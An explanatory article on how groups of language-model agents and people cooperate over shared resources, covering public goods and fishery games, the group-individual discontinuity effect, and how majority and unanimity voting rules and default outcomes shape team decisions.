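# Cooperation and voting rules in groups of language-model agents that share a resource

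## What is a shared-resource dilemma, and what does it mean for a group of agents to decide?

A shared-resource dilemma arises when several parties draw on one pool and each can gain by taking more than its share or contributing less, but all end up worse off if everyone does so. It is a type of what game theorists call a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate. Economists and social psychologists have studied such situations among people for decades. In the last few years, researchers have also studied them with language models, asking some of the same questions. These include whether a group that must settle on one decision cooperates less than a single decision maker, and whether it matters if the group votes by majority or needs every member's consent.

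A language-model agent is a large language model, a program that responds to text with text, together with software that carries out its responses as actions and reports the results back to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes this cycle as planning, acting, observing and repeating. In most experiments on cooperation the cycle is short: the model receives a description of its situation, replies with a number, such as a payment or a catch of fish, and receives the others' choices in the next round. In practice, agents may share computing time on one server, or a fixed daily budget of calls to a paid service that runs out before it resets. In research, they more often share a simulated resource, typically the fish in a lake.

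### Paying into a common pot

The public goods game is the simplest formal version. Each of n players starts with an endowment of e tokens. Player i pays c_i of them into a common pot and keeps the rest. The pot grows by a factor r, and all n players then receive equal parts of it, whoever paid. Player i therefore earns

payoff_i = e − c_i + (r/n) × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n), with 1 < r < n.

The game is a dilemma only when r is greater than 1 and smaller than n. Each contributed token becomes r tokens for the group, so when r is greater than 1, the group does best if everyone contributes everything. But the player who contributed the token gets back only r/n of a token, which is less than one when r is smaller than n. If r were below 1, contributing would leave the group with less, and if r were above n, even a purely selfish player would contribute.

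In a game with four players, 20 tokens each and r = 1.6, every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If only three contribute everything, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each player receives 24. The three contributors end with 24, while the free-rider, who benefits without contributing, also keeps its original 20 and ends with 44.

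| Other players who contribute all 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more by keeping its tokens than by contributing them. A player that cares only about its own payoff in a single round will therefore keep them, whatever it expects the others to do. Four such players earn 20 each, when they could have earned 32 each by all contributing. The outcome in which nobody contributes is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can improve its payoff by changing only its own choice.

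Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had language models play a game with the same endowment and the same factor of 1.6, but with seven agents and fifteen rounds. Larger groups make it more tempting to keep tokens, so two studies can use the same r and still differ in how hard it is to cooperate. With seven players, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 to the player who contributed it. Keeping all 20 therefore gains a player about 15 tokens rather than 12, although full contribution still gives everyone 32.

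### Drawing on a stock that grows back

In a common-pool resource dilemma, players draw from a shared stock instead of contributing to one, and what they leave determines how much they can take later. The standard example for language-model agents is the fishery in GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents harvest, and then the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

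If five agents each take 10 tons of fish a month from a lake that holds 100, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100, and the agents can continue indefinitely. If each wants 12 tons instead, the first harvest of 60 leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 are left. If they split those evenly, each has caught 32 tons in total and the lake is empty. Agents that keep to 10 tons pass that total in the fourth month and have caught 120 tons each after twelve months, the full length of a GovSim run.

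An agent can gain by taking 12 tons even though the group loses. Suppose one agent does this once while the other four take 10 each. The lake keeps 48 tons, which grow to 96, and to bring it back to 100 the five must take 46 tons the next month instead of 50. The group therefore gives up 4 tons for the extra 2. But if all five share that cut equally, the agent that overfished gives up only 0.8 tons and comes out 1.2 ahead, while each of the others is 0.8 behind. Someone who owned the whole lake would lose the full 4 tons, and so would leave the extra fish in the water. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this sole-owner comparison to the economist Anthony Scott in 1955 and contrasts sole ownership with open access, where nobody owns or regulates the resource and users draw from it whenever they benefit from doing so. Garrett Hardin's 1968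 essay made the collapse of such resources famous as the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can avoid it, for instance by monitoring one another and punishing overuse with gradually increasing penalties.

The fishery is a less strict dilemma than a single round of the public goods game, because a selfish user who expects to be fishing next year has some reason to hold back, depending on how much it values the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated this effect for a shared energy reserve with four users, each looking after only its own electricity supply. The reserve lasted when users valued each round at 95 per cent of the round before it, but they ran it down when they gave later rounds sufficiently less weight. A collapsed stock is therefore ambiguous evidence about cooperation, because the agents may have been free-riding, impatient, or bad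 at working out how fast fish grow back.

Some failures over shared resources involve no dilemma. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report running eleven coding agents at once on a single account with a model provider. Three crashed, although the service had enough capacity to serve all eleven in turn. The researchers estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three crashes. This was a coordination problem, because no agent gained anything by colliding with the others. In a simulation from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, an agent that holds back does its own job less well. Five agents share one server, and each performs better the more computing power it requests, but the server cuts everyone's allocation if their total request passes a threshold.

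A model that coordinates well may still share a resource poorly. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran 41 freely downloadable models through six games. In one, a player's payoff is twice the lowest effort anyone makes, minus its own effort, so a player who expects high effort from the rest does best to match it. About 64 per cent of play in that game came close to the best joint outcome, compared with 0.5 per cent in the common-pool game, where a player always gains by taking more.

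### Three things that "group" can mean

In a **population**, several agents share a resource and each makes its own move. The five fishers above are a population. In a **team**, several agents discuss or vote and make one joint move, so the team counts as a single player. In *Restraining free-riders*, an experiment with students, Sauermann and Glassmann (2014) found the word "group" ambiguous, so for part of their design they wrote instead of "communities" of four "actors", where an actor was either one person or a team of three. A community of teams contained twelve people but made four contributions per round. Every member of a team earned the team's full payoff, so each person had the same monetary incentives as someone playing alone.

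In the remaining case, a **population votes on rules that bind its own members**. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built a version of the fishery with five agents. Each agent chooses its own catch, but the group decides jointly on laws, which agents can write as short programs and adopt by majority vote. A law can cap catches, move money between agents or expel one of them.

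The four-player game above, played by agents that care only about their own payoff, shows why findings about one kind of group do not carry over to another.

- As a population of four, each keeps its 20 tokens, and each earns 20.
- Replace every player with a team of three such agents, all paid what their team earns. The members have nothing to disagree about, and each team keeps its 20 tokens.
- Now let the original four vote, before they play, on a rule that obliges everyone to contribute everything. With the rule each earns 32 and without it 20. All four vote for it, and cooperation is complete.

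The agents are no more generous in the last case than in the first. The vote lets them choose between everyone contributing and no one contributing, a choice that neither a lone player nor a team has. An experimenter might therefore call the same agents cooperative after seeing only the vote, or free-riders after seeing only the population.

A team's position in the game also matters. If five agents jointly control the whole lake and nobody else fishes there, they are a sole owner with no rival to exploit, and overfishing would be a planning error. To learn whether deciding as a team makes agents less cooperative, an experimenter has to compare a team with a single agent in the same position, against the same kind of opponents and with the same stakes per member. Few studies of language-model agents do this, so much of the evidence is indirect.

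### Voting rules and the default outcome

Any team needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns its members' votes or proposals into one decision. Under majority rule, a proposal passes if more than half of the voters accept it, such as two of three or three of five. Under unanimity rule, it passes only if every voter accepts it, so each voter has a veto. For example, two members of a three-member team in the public goods game might each want to contribute all 20 of their tokens, while the third wants to contribute nothing. If they decided separately, they would contribute 40 of their 60 tokens. Under majority rule, the two can outvote the third and the team contributes all 60. Under unanimity rule, the team cannot decide until someone concedes.

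The default outcome is the result that holds if no proposal passes, and it differs a good deal between experiments. Sauermann and Glassmann's experiment had no default. Team members each entered a number, saw one another's votes if too few matched, and voted again until two members (under majority rule) or all three (under unanimity) agreed. A member who refused to agree could prolong the voting but not end it. In the fishery with laws, a failed vote leaves the existing rules in place, and the agents keep harvesting under them. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) used a single vote on a single offer, and if the offer was rejected, each party received a fixed fallback payoff.

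Under unanimity, whom a veto helps depends on what happens when the team cannot agree. Suppose a team has two willing contributors and one free-rider. If the team contributes nothing by default, the free-rider can get its way by refusing every proposal. If the team contributes everything by default, refusing doesn't help the free-rider, and the veto protects the two contributors instead. A description of an experiment therefore needs to specify the default as well as the unanimity requirement.

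### Measuring cooperation

Kumar and colleagues define cooperation as the willingness to accept a personal loss for the benefit of a group. Experiments in this field usually measure cooperation by contributions, the survival of the shared resource, or mutual gain.

The natural measure in a public goods game is how much players contribute, either as an average number of tokens or as a share of their endowment. High contributions need not mean that the players do well. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents running on GPT-4o-mini contributed more than agents running on GPT-4o (14.9 tokens a round against 13.7) but earned less (41.4 against 48.1). Payoffs in that game also depended on whether an agent chose, each round, to join an institution whose members could reward or punish one another. Every member received 20 extra tokens for that purpose and kept what it did not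 spend. The GPT-4o agents joined about 98 per cent of the time and the GPT-4o-mini agents about 59 per cent. This difference in joining rates was worth about 7.7 tokens a round, more than the whole gap in earnings.

A group can also contribute more than it needs to. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which the players avert a disaster if enough of them contribute. Suppose each of four players starts with 1 and can either keep or contribute it, and everyone receives 2 if at least two contribute. The group ends with 10 in total when exactly two contribute, but only 8 when all four do. If only one contributes, the group ends with 3, less than the 4 it would have if nobody did.

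For a fishery, the usual measure is survival, either the number of months the stock stays above the collapse point or the share of runs in which it lasts to the end. Groups that fish too little score well on this measure. Five agents that take 5 tons each never endanger the lake, but after twelve months each has 60 tons when it could have had 120. Piatti and colleagues noticed that some models argued for limits below what the lake could bear. They report total catch, efficiency, equality and the frequency of overuse alside survival because no single number describes the state of such a game. The largest catch can even require emptying the lake, since a group that knows which month is the last catches the most by preserving the stock until then and taking all of it. Rehm counts a run as a success if it reaches the twelfth round and no agent has starved, so a population that votes out two members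 and feeds the other three scores the same as one that keeps all five.

An outcome meets the standard of mutual gain if it leaves every party better off than the default would. Ali applies this standard to a bargaining game with no common pool, in which a language model plays three representatives, each told to get the most for its own constituency. In one game, the default was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three constituencies. The representative who controlled the agenda passed over a plan worth 51, 58 and 60 and proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no and the other two voted yes. Because the rule was unanimity, the proposal failed and all three got the default, for a total of 125 points. Under majority rule, the same votes would have passed the proposal, for a total of 181. Majority rule would have been better on the number of agreements and total points,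 but it would have left the second constituency nine points below the default. Neither rule would have produced mutual gain in this game, because the plan that would have helped all three never came to a vote.

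## Do groups of people cooperate less than individuals?

When groups of people face other groups in a social dilemma, they usually cooperate less than individuals who face other individuals. Social psychologists call this the discontinuity effect, a name John Thibaut chose because groups were often hostile to each other while the same people were friendly one to one. The effect is common but far from universal, and in some experiments teams have cooperated more than individuals.

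### The standard experiment

Most experiments on the effect use the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma with two players who each choose between cooperating and competing. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, used a version with these payoffs, in credits that participants expected to exchange for a reward:

| The other player's choice | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from competing |
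|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 60 | 80 |
| Compete | 20 | 40 |

Competing always earns a player 20 more credits than cooperating and reduces the other player's earnings by 40. If both players compete, each earns 40 credits instead of the 60 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

Some participants play such a game one-on-one. Others play in a group, often of three people, against another group, with the same stakes per person. The experimenters then compare how often people compete in the two conditions.

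Wildschut and Insko ran the experiment with 398 students at the University of Southampton. Each student made one choice without communicating with anyone. Those in the group condition were told that they belonged to a group of about ten that would decide by majority vote. With the payoffs above, 69 per cent of group members chose to compete, compared with 43 per cent of individuals. The gap was smaller in most of the four other conditions, in which one side had more control over the payoffs than the other. Across all five conditions, 74 per cent of group members and 63 per cent of individuals competed. The 26-point gap in the standard game is a rough estimate, because each condition had only about 40 group members and 40 individuals, and the differences between the gaps were not statistically significant.

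The researchers recorded what each member chose and did not count the groups' votes, so the results show how belonging to a group affects a person's choice but not what a team would decide after discussion. In the standard design, groups face groups and individuals face individuals, so the extra competition may come from being in a group, from facing one, or from both.

### When the effect grows and when it disappears

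*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons of groups with individuals from 48 experiments and found that groups were generally more competitive. According to Wildschut and Insko, only one of those experiments had more participants than their own, which had 398. The size of the effect varies too much for a single number to describe it well. The gap in competitive choices ranged from 1 to 36 percentage points across the conditions of the 2025 experiment and of *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015).

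The 2003 review identified four moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with a larger or smaller effect.

How much less groups cooperate than individuals depends partly on the opponent's behaviour. In some experiments the opponent chose freely, while in others the experimenter fixed its behaviour in advance. The difference was larger when the opponent chose freely or always cooperated than when it reciprocated, answering cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition. This fits an explanation based on greed, because a player can repeatedly exploit an opponent that always cooperates, but a reciprocating opponent soon makes exploitation unprofitable.

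The effect was also larger when group members made one decision together than when each made their own. A team that acts as a single player is most like a group that decides jointly, so experiments in which members choose separately may underestimate the effect for such teams.

More surprisingly, the gap in cooperation between individuals and groups was larger when participants could talk freely, although talking is an obvious way to arrange cooperation. Talk helps only if each side believes the other's promises and keeps its own. If groups distrust each other more than individuals do, or are more willing to exploit an opponent who has promised to cooperate, talking will help individuals more and widen the gap.

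Finally, the effect grew with the severity of the conflict of interest. The review compared experiments that differed in many ways at once, so the associations it found need not be causal, but this one has direct experimental support. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001), in *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, varied how much one side's gain came at the other side's expense. As the conflict increased, groups competed more often but individuals did not. The change was greater for groups of women than for groups of men. The same researchers found an effect of similar size when participants made and traded origami figures instead of choosing from a table of payoffs, so the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of abstract games.

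Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, tested whether groups still compete more than individuals in games where the players' interests overlap more. They found that groups did so in Chicken, where mutual competition is the worst outcome for both sides, so a player who expects the other to compete does better to give way. They did not find this difference in Leader and Battle of the Sexes, two games where players do well by coordinating. In those games, both individuals and groups took turns getting the better outcome. The participants still saw themselves as two groups, but this was not enough to make them compete.

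In a further experiment with two versions of Chicken, the effect disappeared when mutual competition led to very low payoffs. If groups restrain themselves when the joint loss is large and obvious, the effect may be weaker for a fishery near collapse than for a single round of a public goods game. This is an extrapolation, since Wolf and colleagues studied games between two sides, with no resource that regrows.

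### Greed, fear and loyalty to the group

Researchers usually attribute the effect to greed, fear or both. A greedy player competes to get more than mutual cooperation would give it. A fearful player competes because it expects the other side to compete and wants to avoid the lowest payoff. Wildschut and Insko list several reasons people in groups might be greedier or more afraid.

Groups may cooperate less than individuals because their members can support each other's selfish choices. A person deciding alone has nobody to approve of a choice to compete, whereas a group member may find others who agree. The larger effect for joint decisions fits this account, as does an earlier experiment that Wildschut and colleagues describe in their 2015 paper. Members of three-person groups first stated their own preferences and then discussed the game until they reached a consensus. Groups competed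 in 91 per cent of cases when two of the three members had initially wanted to compete, but cooperated in only 48 per cent when two had initially wanted to cooperate.

This asymmetry alone could produce a sizeable gap. Suppose that each person is equally likely to favour either choice, independently of the others, and that groups always follow a unanimous preference. One group in eight begins with three members who want to compete, three in eight with two such members, and three in eight with one. The overall rate of competition is then

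1/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 0.91 + 3/8 × 0.52 ≈ 0.66.

Individuals would compete half the time and groups about two-thirds of the time, although the same kinds of people make up both. Discussion cannot fully explain this difference, because the group members in Wildschut and Insko's experiment competed more than individuals even though they never spoke to one another.

**Reduced identifiability.** Being in a group may also make people greedier because outsiders can't tell which members wanted to compete, so each member can avoid blame. The 2015 experiment provides some evidence that this isn't the main cause. Wildschut and colleagues seated 236 female students in separate cubicles, three on each side of a laboratory. Each student spoke for a minute by video with the person in the opposite cubicle, then made her own choice in a prisoner's dilemma with that person. In the group condition, the three students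 on one side formed a group and expected to share their earnings equally. Each group member therefore had a visible, individual opponent, like the other participants.

The researchers told half of the students that they would later meet the other two people on their side to discuss their decisions. The rest expected to leave separately and to have their decisions kept anonymous.

| Share who competed | Individuals | Group members |
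|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss their decision | 14% | 50% |
| Expected to remain anonymous | 17% | 26% |

Group members competed less when they were anonymous, although a simple version of the identifiability account predicts the opposite. But in this experiment they were anonymous mainly to their own side. Being hidden from the opponent could still make people more competitive in other settings.

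**A norm of favouring one's own group.** Members may compete because they think their group expects it of them. Wildschut and colleagues asked the students which choice they believed the other two people on their side wanted them to make. In groups, about half of the answers were "compete", whether or not the students expected a meeting. Among individuals, the share was 14 per cent with a meeting and 22 per cent without. In groups, this belief clearly predicted competition only when members expected to answer for their decisions at a meeting.

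In *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Pinter, Insko and colleagues likewise found that leaders accountable to their group competed more than individuals did. An accountable member might compete only to avoid an awkward conversation afterwards, without feeling any duty to the group. Wildschut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their experiment cannot rule it out.

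Concern for the group may also serve as an excuse. A person who would feel selfish taking 80 credits from a stranger can tell herself that she is doing it for her teammates. In the 2015 experiment, members who expected anonymity also had this excuse, since they expected to share their earnings. Their 9-point gap over individuals was not statistically significant, which suggests that the excuse has little effect without accountability, though the sample was too small to show that it has none. Wildschut and Insko also cite findings that people who are prone to guilt compete less than others when they play as individuals, but more than others when they play for a group and are thinking about its welfare. If groups made people competitive only by weakening their consciences, people prone to guilt should not have become more competitive.

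People may compete with groups in self-defence because they expect groups to be aggressive. An experimenter can separate this fear from greed by changing one side and watching how the other responds. Insko, Wildschut and Cohen (2013) did this with two sets of three people in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. They varied whether the members of one set shared a common fate, and kept the members of the other set in separate rooms as observers. When the first set shared a common fate, its members competed more, and so did the observers, whose own situation had not changed. The researchers' statistical analysis linked the observers' behaviour to fear of what now looked like a unified group, and competition by members of a set that shared a fate to greed.

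In the 2025 experiment, greed seems to have mattered more than fear. With equal power, group members did not expect worse behaviour from the other side than individuals did (their negative expectations averaged 3.27 on a seven-point scale, against 3.38 for individuals). But they reported a stronger wish to earn more than the other side, averaging 4.41 against 3.45 for individuals. Participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason. Fear and greed could also contribute in different proportions in different games, and the experiments do not show how much of the overall effect each explains.

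### What teams do in economists' games

Economists have compared teams with individuals in a wider range of games. In *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (2012), Kugler, Kausel and Kocher reviewed 25 years of this research and concluded that groups behave more like the rational and selfish players of game theory than individuals do. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reached a similar conclusion in a review from the same year. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012), which introduces their review, points out that this behaviour does not always benefit the groups themselves.

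In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money. The responder can accept the division or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Wildschut and Insko cite experiments by Bornstein and Yaniv and by Robert and Carnevale in which groups demanded a larger share as proposers than individuals did. Groups may demand more because they are greedier or because they are better at guessing what the responder will accept. The dictator game rules out the second explanation because the other player cannot reject the division. In a dictator game experiment by Luhan and colleagues, groups still kept more than individuals did.

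In the trust game, fear of being exploited can also reduce cooperation. A sender decides how much money to pass to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. If a sender passes 10 and the experimenter triples it, the receiver can return 15 and leave both better off. But a selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender that expects selfishness passes nothing. When Kugler and colleagues ran this game in 2007, groups passed less than individuals but were about as generous in returning money, which looks more like distrust than greed.

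In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger part of a pot or let the pot grow. Both can earn more if they keep going for a while. However, a player who expects the other to stop at the next turn does best to stop now, and if both players reason this way backwards from the last turn, the first player stops immediately. Bornstein and colleagues found in 2004 that groups stopped earlier than individuals. More strategic reasoning can therefore leave two groups with less money than two more trusting individuals.

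Some results do not fit the general conclusion. In 1997, Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui had teams of two play the dictator game with twice the money that an individual had. The joint decision tended to follow the member who wanted to give more. The three-person groups described above leaned towards competition, so this result suggests that discussion does not always favour the selfish member. A dictator has no opponent to fear or beat, which may make it easier for a member to argue for giving.

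Ronald Bosman and colleagues compared groups and individuals in the power-to-take game, in which one player decides what share of the other's income to take, and the other can destroy its own income before the first player takes it. They found no clear difference. One such result is weaker evidence than a difference in the opposite direction would be, but it shows that groups do not reliably behave differently from individuals when they have an opportunity to exploit someone.

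### When teams can vote for sanctions

The most relevant contrary evidence for shared resources comes from *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices* (Kamei and Tabero, 2022). Its 408 participants, recruited at the University of York, played a public goods game in populations of three players. As in Sauermann and Glassmann's experiment, a player was either one person or a team of three, with the same stakes per person. Each player received 20 points per period for 24 periods. Each contributed point returned 0.6 points to each of the three players, so a player earned 0.4 points more by keeping a point than by contributing it.

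Before each decision, team members could chat by computer for 60 seconds. Each member then entered an amount, and the median became the team's contribution. Members entered identical amounts in 2,049 of 2,448 contribution decisions, so discussion had usually led to agreement before the voting rule could affect the result.

In some populations, players could not punish one another. In the others, from the fifth period on, players voted every four periods on which of two systems to use. Under informal punishment, each player could pay to reduce another's earnings. Under formal sanctions, all three players voted each period on the fine for each point a player kept, and the median vote set the fine. This system had a fixed cost of 4 points per player per period and a further cost for collecting fines.

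Possible fines ranged from 0 to 1.2 per point in steps of 0.2. In the version with weaker punishment, a player gained 0.4 for each point it kept. A fine of 0.2 cost it 0.24 per point, including its share of the collection costs, so free-riding was still profitable. A fine of 0.4 cost 0.48 and made contributing the better choice even for a selfish player. Three selfish players would contribute nothing and earn 16 points each with no fine, but would contribute everything and earn 32 each under a fine of 0.4 or more, so voting for a fine that high was in every player's own interest.

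| Average after the first four periods | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution without punishment | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Contribution with weaker punishment available | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Contribution with stronger punishment available | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| Votes for a fine of zero, weaker punishment | 64% | 34% |
| Votes for a fine of zero, stronger punishment | 54% | 28% |
| Fine adopted, weaker punishment | 0.11 | 0.64 |
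| Fine adopted, stronger punishment | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Without punishment, teams and individuals contributed almost the same. Kamei and Tabero call this unsurprising, because free-riding drives contributions down in such games and leaves little room for a difference. But both kinds of player still contributed about half their points, so teams could have contributed much less if they had been more selfish. In an earlier experiment by Kamei with populations of only two players, teams cooperated much more than individuals. The discontinuity effect seen in the prisoner's dilemma therefore does not always appear in a repeated public goods game.

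Once the players could vote on sanctions, teams did much better. They voted for deterrent fines in 57 per cent of cases with weaker punishment and 67 per cent with stronger punishment. Combining members' votes cannot account for this. In the version with weaker punishment, 64 per cent of individual votes were for a fine of zero. If teams of three had combined independent votes like these, they would have chosen zero about 70 per cent of the time, but real teams did so 34 per cent of the time. Kamei and Tabero favour the "truth wins" explanation, in which a member who understands why a deterrent fine is worthwhile persuades the others.

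Under this explanation, the result is closer to those of the other economic experiments than it first appears. A team that is better at working out its own interest will compete more in a single prisoner's dilemma, and will also vote more often for a fine that makes everyone contribute. But short-term self-interest cannot explain why teams contributed twice as much as individuals (15.1 points against 7.5) even when the fine was too low to deter free-riding. The teams may have thought further ahead about the value of keeping cooperation going.

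The individuals in York were also an unusually weak comparison group. In an earlier American experiment with a similar sanctioning system and populations of five, almost all individuals set up deterrent fines, so teams would have had less room to do better. The main comparison is also small, with 22 populations of individuals and 22 of teams. The difference in contributions is statistically clear, but the difference in earnings (25.3 points for individuals and 29.9 for teams) falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

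In studies of people, groups tend to compete more than individuals do. This tendency is strongest when a group faces another group, their interests conflict sharply, and they have little reason to fear retaliation. Communication can increase or reduce cooperation. Talking with an opponent seems to help individuals more than groups, while talking within a team may help its members see the value of a rule that restrains everyone, if such a rule is available.

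## How can a voting rule change cooperation when no voter changes its mind?

A team can cooperate more or less than its members would alone, even if joining it does not change what any of them wants. The team has to combine its members' preferences into one decision, and different voting rules can produce different decisions from the same preferences. This effect can be large, so an experimenter who finds a difference in cooperation between teams and individuals should work out how much of it the voting rule could produce before attributing the difference to greed, fear or persuasion.

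### Voting on an amount

Suppose a team of three has 20 tokens and must decide how many to put into a common pot. One member wants to contribute 0, another 10 and the third 20. Under majority rule, 10 beats every other amount in a two-way vote. The members who want 0 and 10 vote for 10 over a higher amount, such as 14, and the members who want 10 and 20 vote for 10 over a lower amount, such as 6. Duncan Black published the general result, now called the median voter theorem, in 1948. With an odd number of voters, the amount the middle voter wants defeats every alternative.

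Majority rule therefore limits the influence of both a lone free-rider and a lone contributor. If the members want to contribute 0, 18 and 20, the median is 18, but they would contribute an average of 12.7 if each decided separately. If they want to contribute 0, 2 and 20, the median is 2 and the average is 7.3.

Exaggeration does not help a member if the team takes the median of the amounts entered, as Kamei and Tabero's teams did. Members who want 4, 10 and 20 will contribute 10 even if the first enters 0 instead of 4. If the team took the average, the same exaggeration would lower the contribution from 11.3 to 10. Under majority rule, the repeated ballots in Sauermann and Glassmann's experiment put the middle member in a strong position, because the other two must compete to reach an agreement with her, but the group may still not choose the median.

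The theorem assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has one favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they lie from it in either direction. A member breaks this assumption if it regards half a contribution as wasted and so ranks the amounts 20, 0, 10 from best to worst. If a second member ranks them 0, 10, 20 and a third ranks them 10, 20, 0, then 0 beats 10, 10 beats 20, and 20 beats 0, each by two votes to one. No amount beats both of the others, so the result depends on the order in which the team votes on them.

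Under unanimity rule, any amount between the lowest and the highest that any member wants can survive, even when preferences are single-peaked, as Sauermann and Glassmann point out. If the members want 0, 10 and 20 and are considering 10, the first will object to any increase and the third to any decrease. The same two members would block any change from 3 or 17. Predicting what the team will contribute therefore also requires knowing what happens if it fails to agree.

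### The default outcome

With a veto, the member whose preferred contribution matches the default gets its way, whether the default is 0 or 20. If everyone dislikes the default, such as losing all the tokens, each member may prefer even its least favourite contribution to no agreement. The outcome then depends on who makes the offers and who gives in first.

*Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules* (Glassmann and Sauermann, 2012) contrasts this indeterminacy with a well-known argument for unanimity. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated unanimity as the ideal rule, since nobody would consent to a decision that left them worse off. They accepted less demanding rules only because unanimous agreement takes so much time and effort.

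Glassmann and Sauermann give the example of several communities that could build a treatment plant to clean a polluted river. A majority might put the plant where its noise and smell burden a few residents, who could prevent this if they had a veto. But a single community could also veto the plant to save money, and the river would stay polluted. A veto protects each party only from ending up worse off than under the default, which here is a polluted river. It also gives more bargaining power to a party that can tolerate having no agreement than to one that urgently needs one. Glassmann and Sauermann conclude that the outcome depends on the most patient member with a veto, who could be selfish or generous. They could predict lower contributions under unanimity only by adding the psychological hypothesis that selfish people are more stubborn.

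### Voting yes or no

The effect of the default is easiest to calculate when a team votes on a single proposal, such as a limit on how much fish it catches. Suppose each of three members votes for restraint with probability p, independently of the others. For a language-model agent, p could be the share of its replies that favour restraint when it is given the same description many times.

With p = 0.7, all three vote for restraint with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The team therefore adopts restraint with probability 0.784 under majority rule, but only 0.343 if all three must vote for it. If restraint is the default and ends only when all three vote against it, it continues with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.

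A team might also have no default and vote until everyone agrees. If members vote with no memory of earlier ballots, the probability of restraint is the chance that a ballot is unanimous for restraint divided by the chance that it is unanimous either way, which is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.927.

| How the decision is made | Probability of restraint, p = 0.7 | Probability of restraint, p = 0.4 |
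|---|---|---|
| One agent decides alone | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| Three vote by majority | 0.784 | 0.352 |
| Three must agree to adopt restraint | 0.343 | 0.064 |
| Three must agree to abandon restraint | 0.973 | 0.784 |
| Three vote again until all agree | 0.927 | 0.229 |

The agents are the same in every row, but an experimenter who compared the first and third rows might conclude that teams make agents selfish, while one who compared the first and fourth might conclude the opposite. At p = 0.4, most votes go against restraint, yet a team that starts with restraint and needs a unanimous vote to abandon it keeps it 78 per cent of the time.

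Under majority rule, the default makes no difference if the number of voters is odd and nobody abstains, because one side always has more than half the votes. With four voters, a tie is possible and leaves the default in place. If p = 0.7, the probability of restraint is then 0.652 if a majority must adopt it and 0.916 if a majority must abandon it. This could matter in the fishery where Rehm's agents vote on laws, because a population that starts with five voters may shrink to four.

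In Ali's bargaining experiments, GPT-4.1 voted under majority rule on 24 final offers in games where the parties' interests conflicted. Fifteen offers passed, and each left one constituency worse off than the fallback would have. Requiring three yes votes would have blocked all fifteen with the same ballots.

### Larger teams and unequal members

Under majority rule, adding voters makes the option that each voter is more likely to support more likely to win. With p = 0.7, the probability of restraint rises from 0.784 with three voters to 0.837 with five and about 0.98 with twenty-five. With p = 0.4, it falls from 0.352 with three voters to 0.317 with five. Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the team grows, and five voters with p = 0.7 all support restraint only 17 per cent of the time.

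The Marquis de Condorcet used the same arithmetic in 1785 to argue for majority decisions. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) states his theorem for independent voters who are equally likely to be right, and more likely to be right than wrong. A larger odd-numbered group of such voters is more likely to choose correctly, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The arithmetic also applies to a vote in a social dilemma, which may have no correct answer, only a conflict between private and common interests. If the voters are mostly selfish, majority voting makes the group's decisions more reliably selfish.

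Adding voters may not make restraint more likely when members differ in how often they favour it. Suppose an agent that favours restraint with probability 0.9 joins two that favour it with probability 0.6. Under majority rule, the three adopt restraint with probability 0.792, which is lower than the first agent's 0.9 but higher than the members' average of 0.7. A mixed team can therefore look more or less cooperative than "a single agent", depending on which agent the experimenter compares it with.

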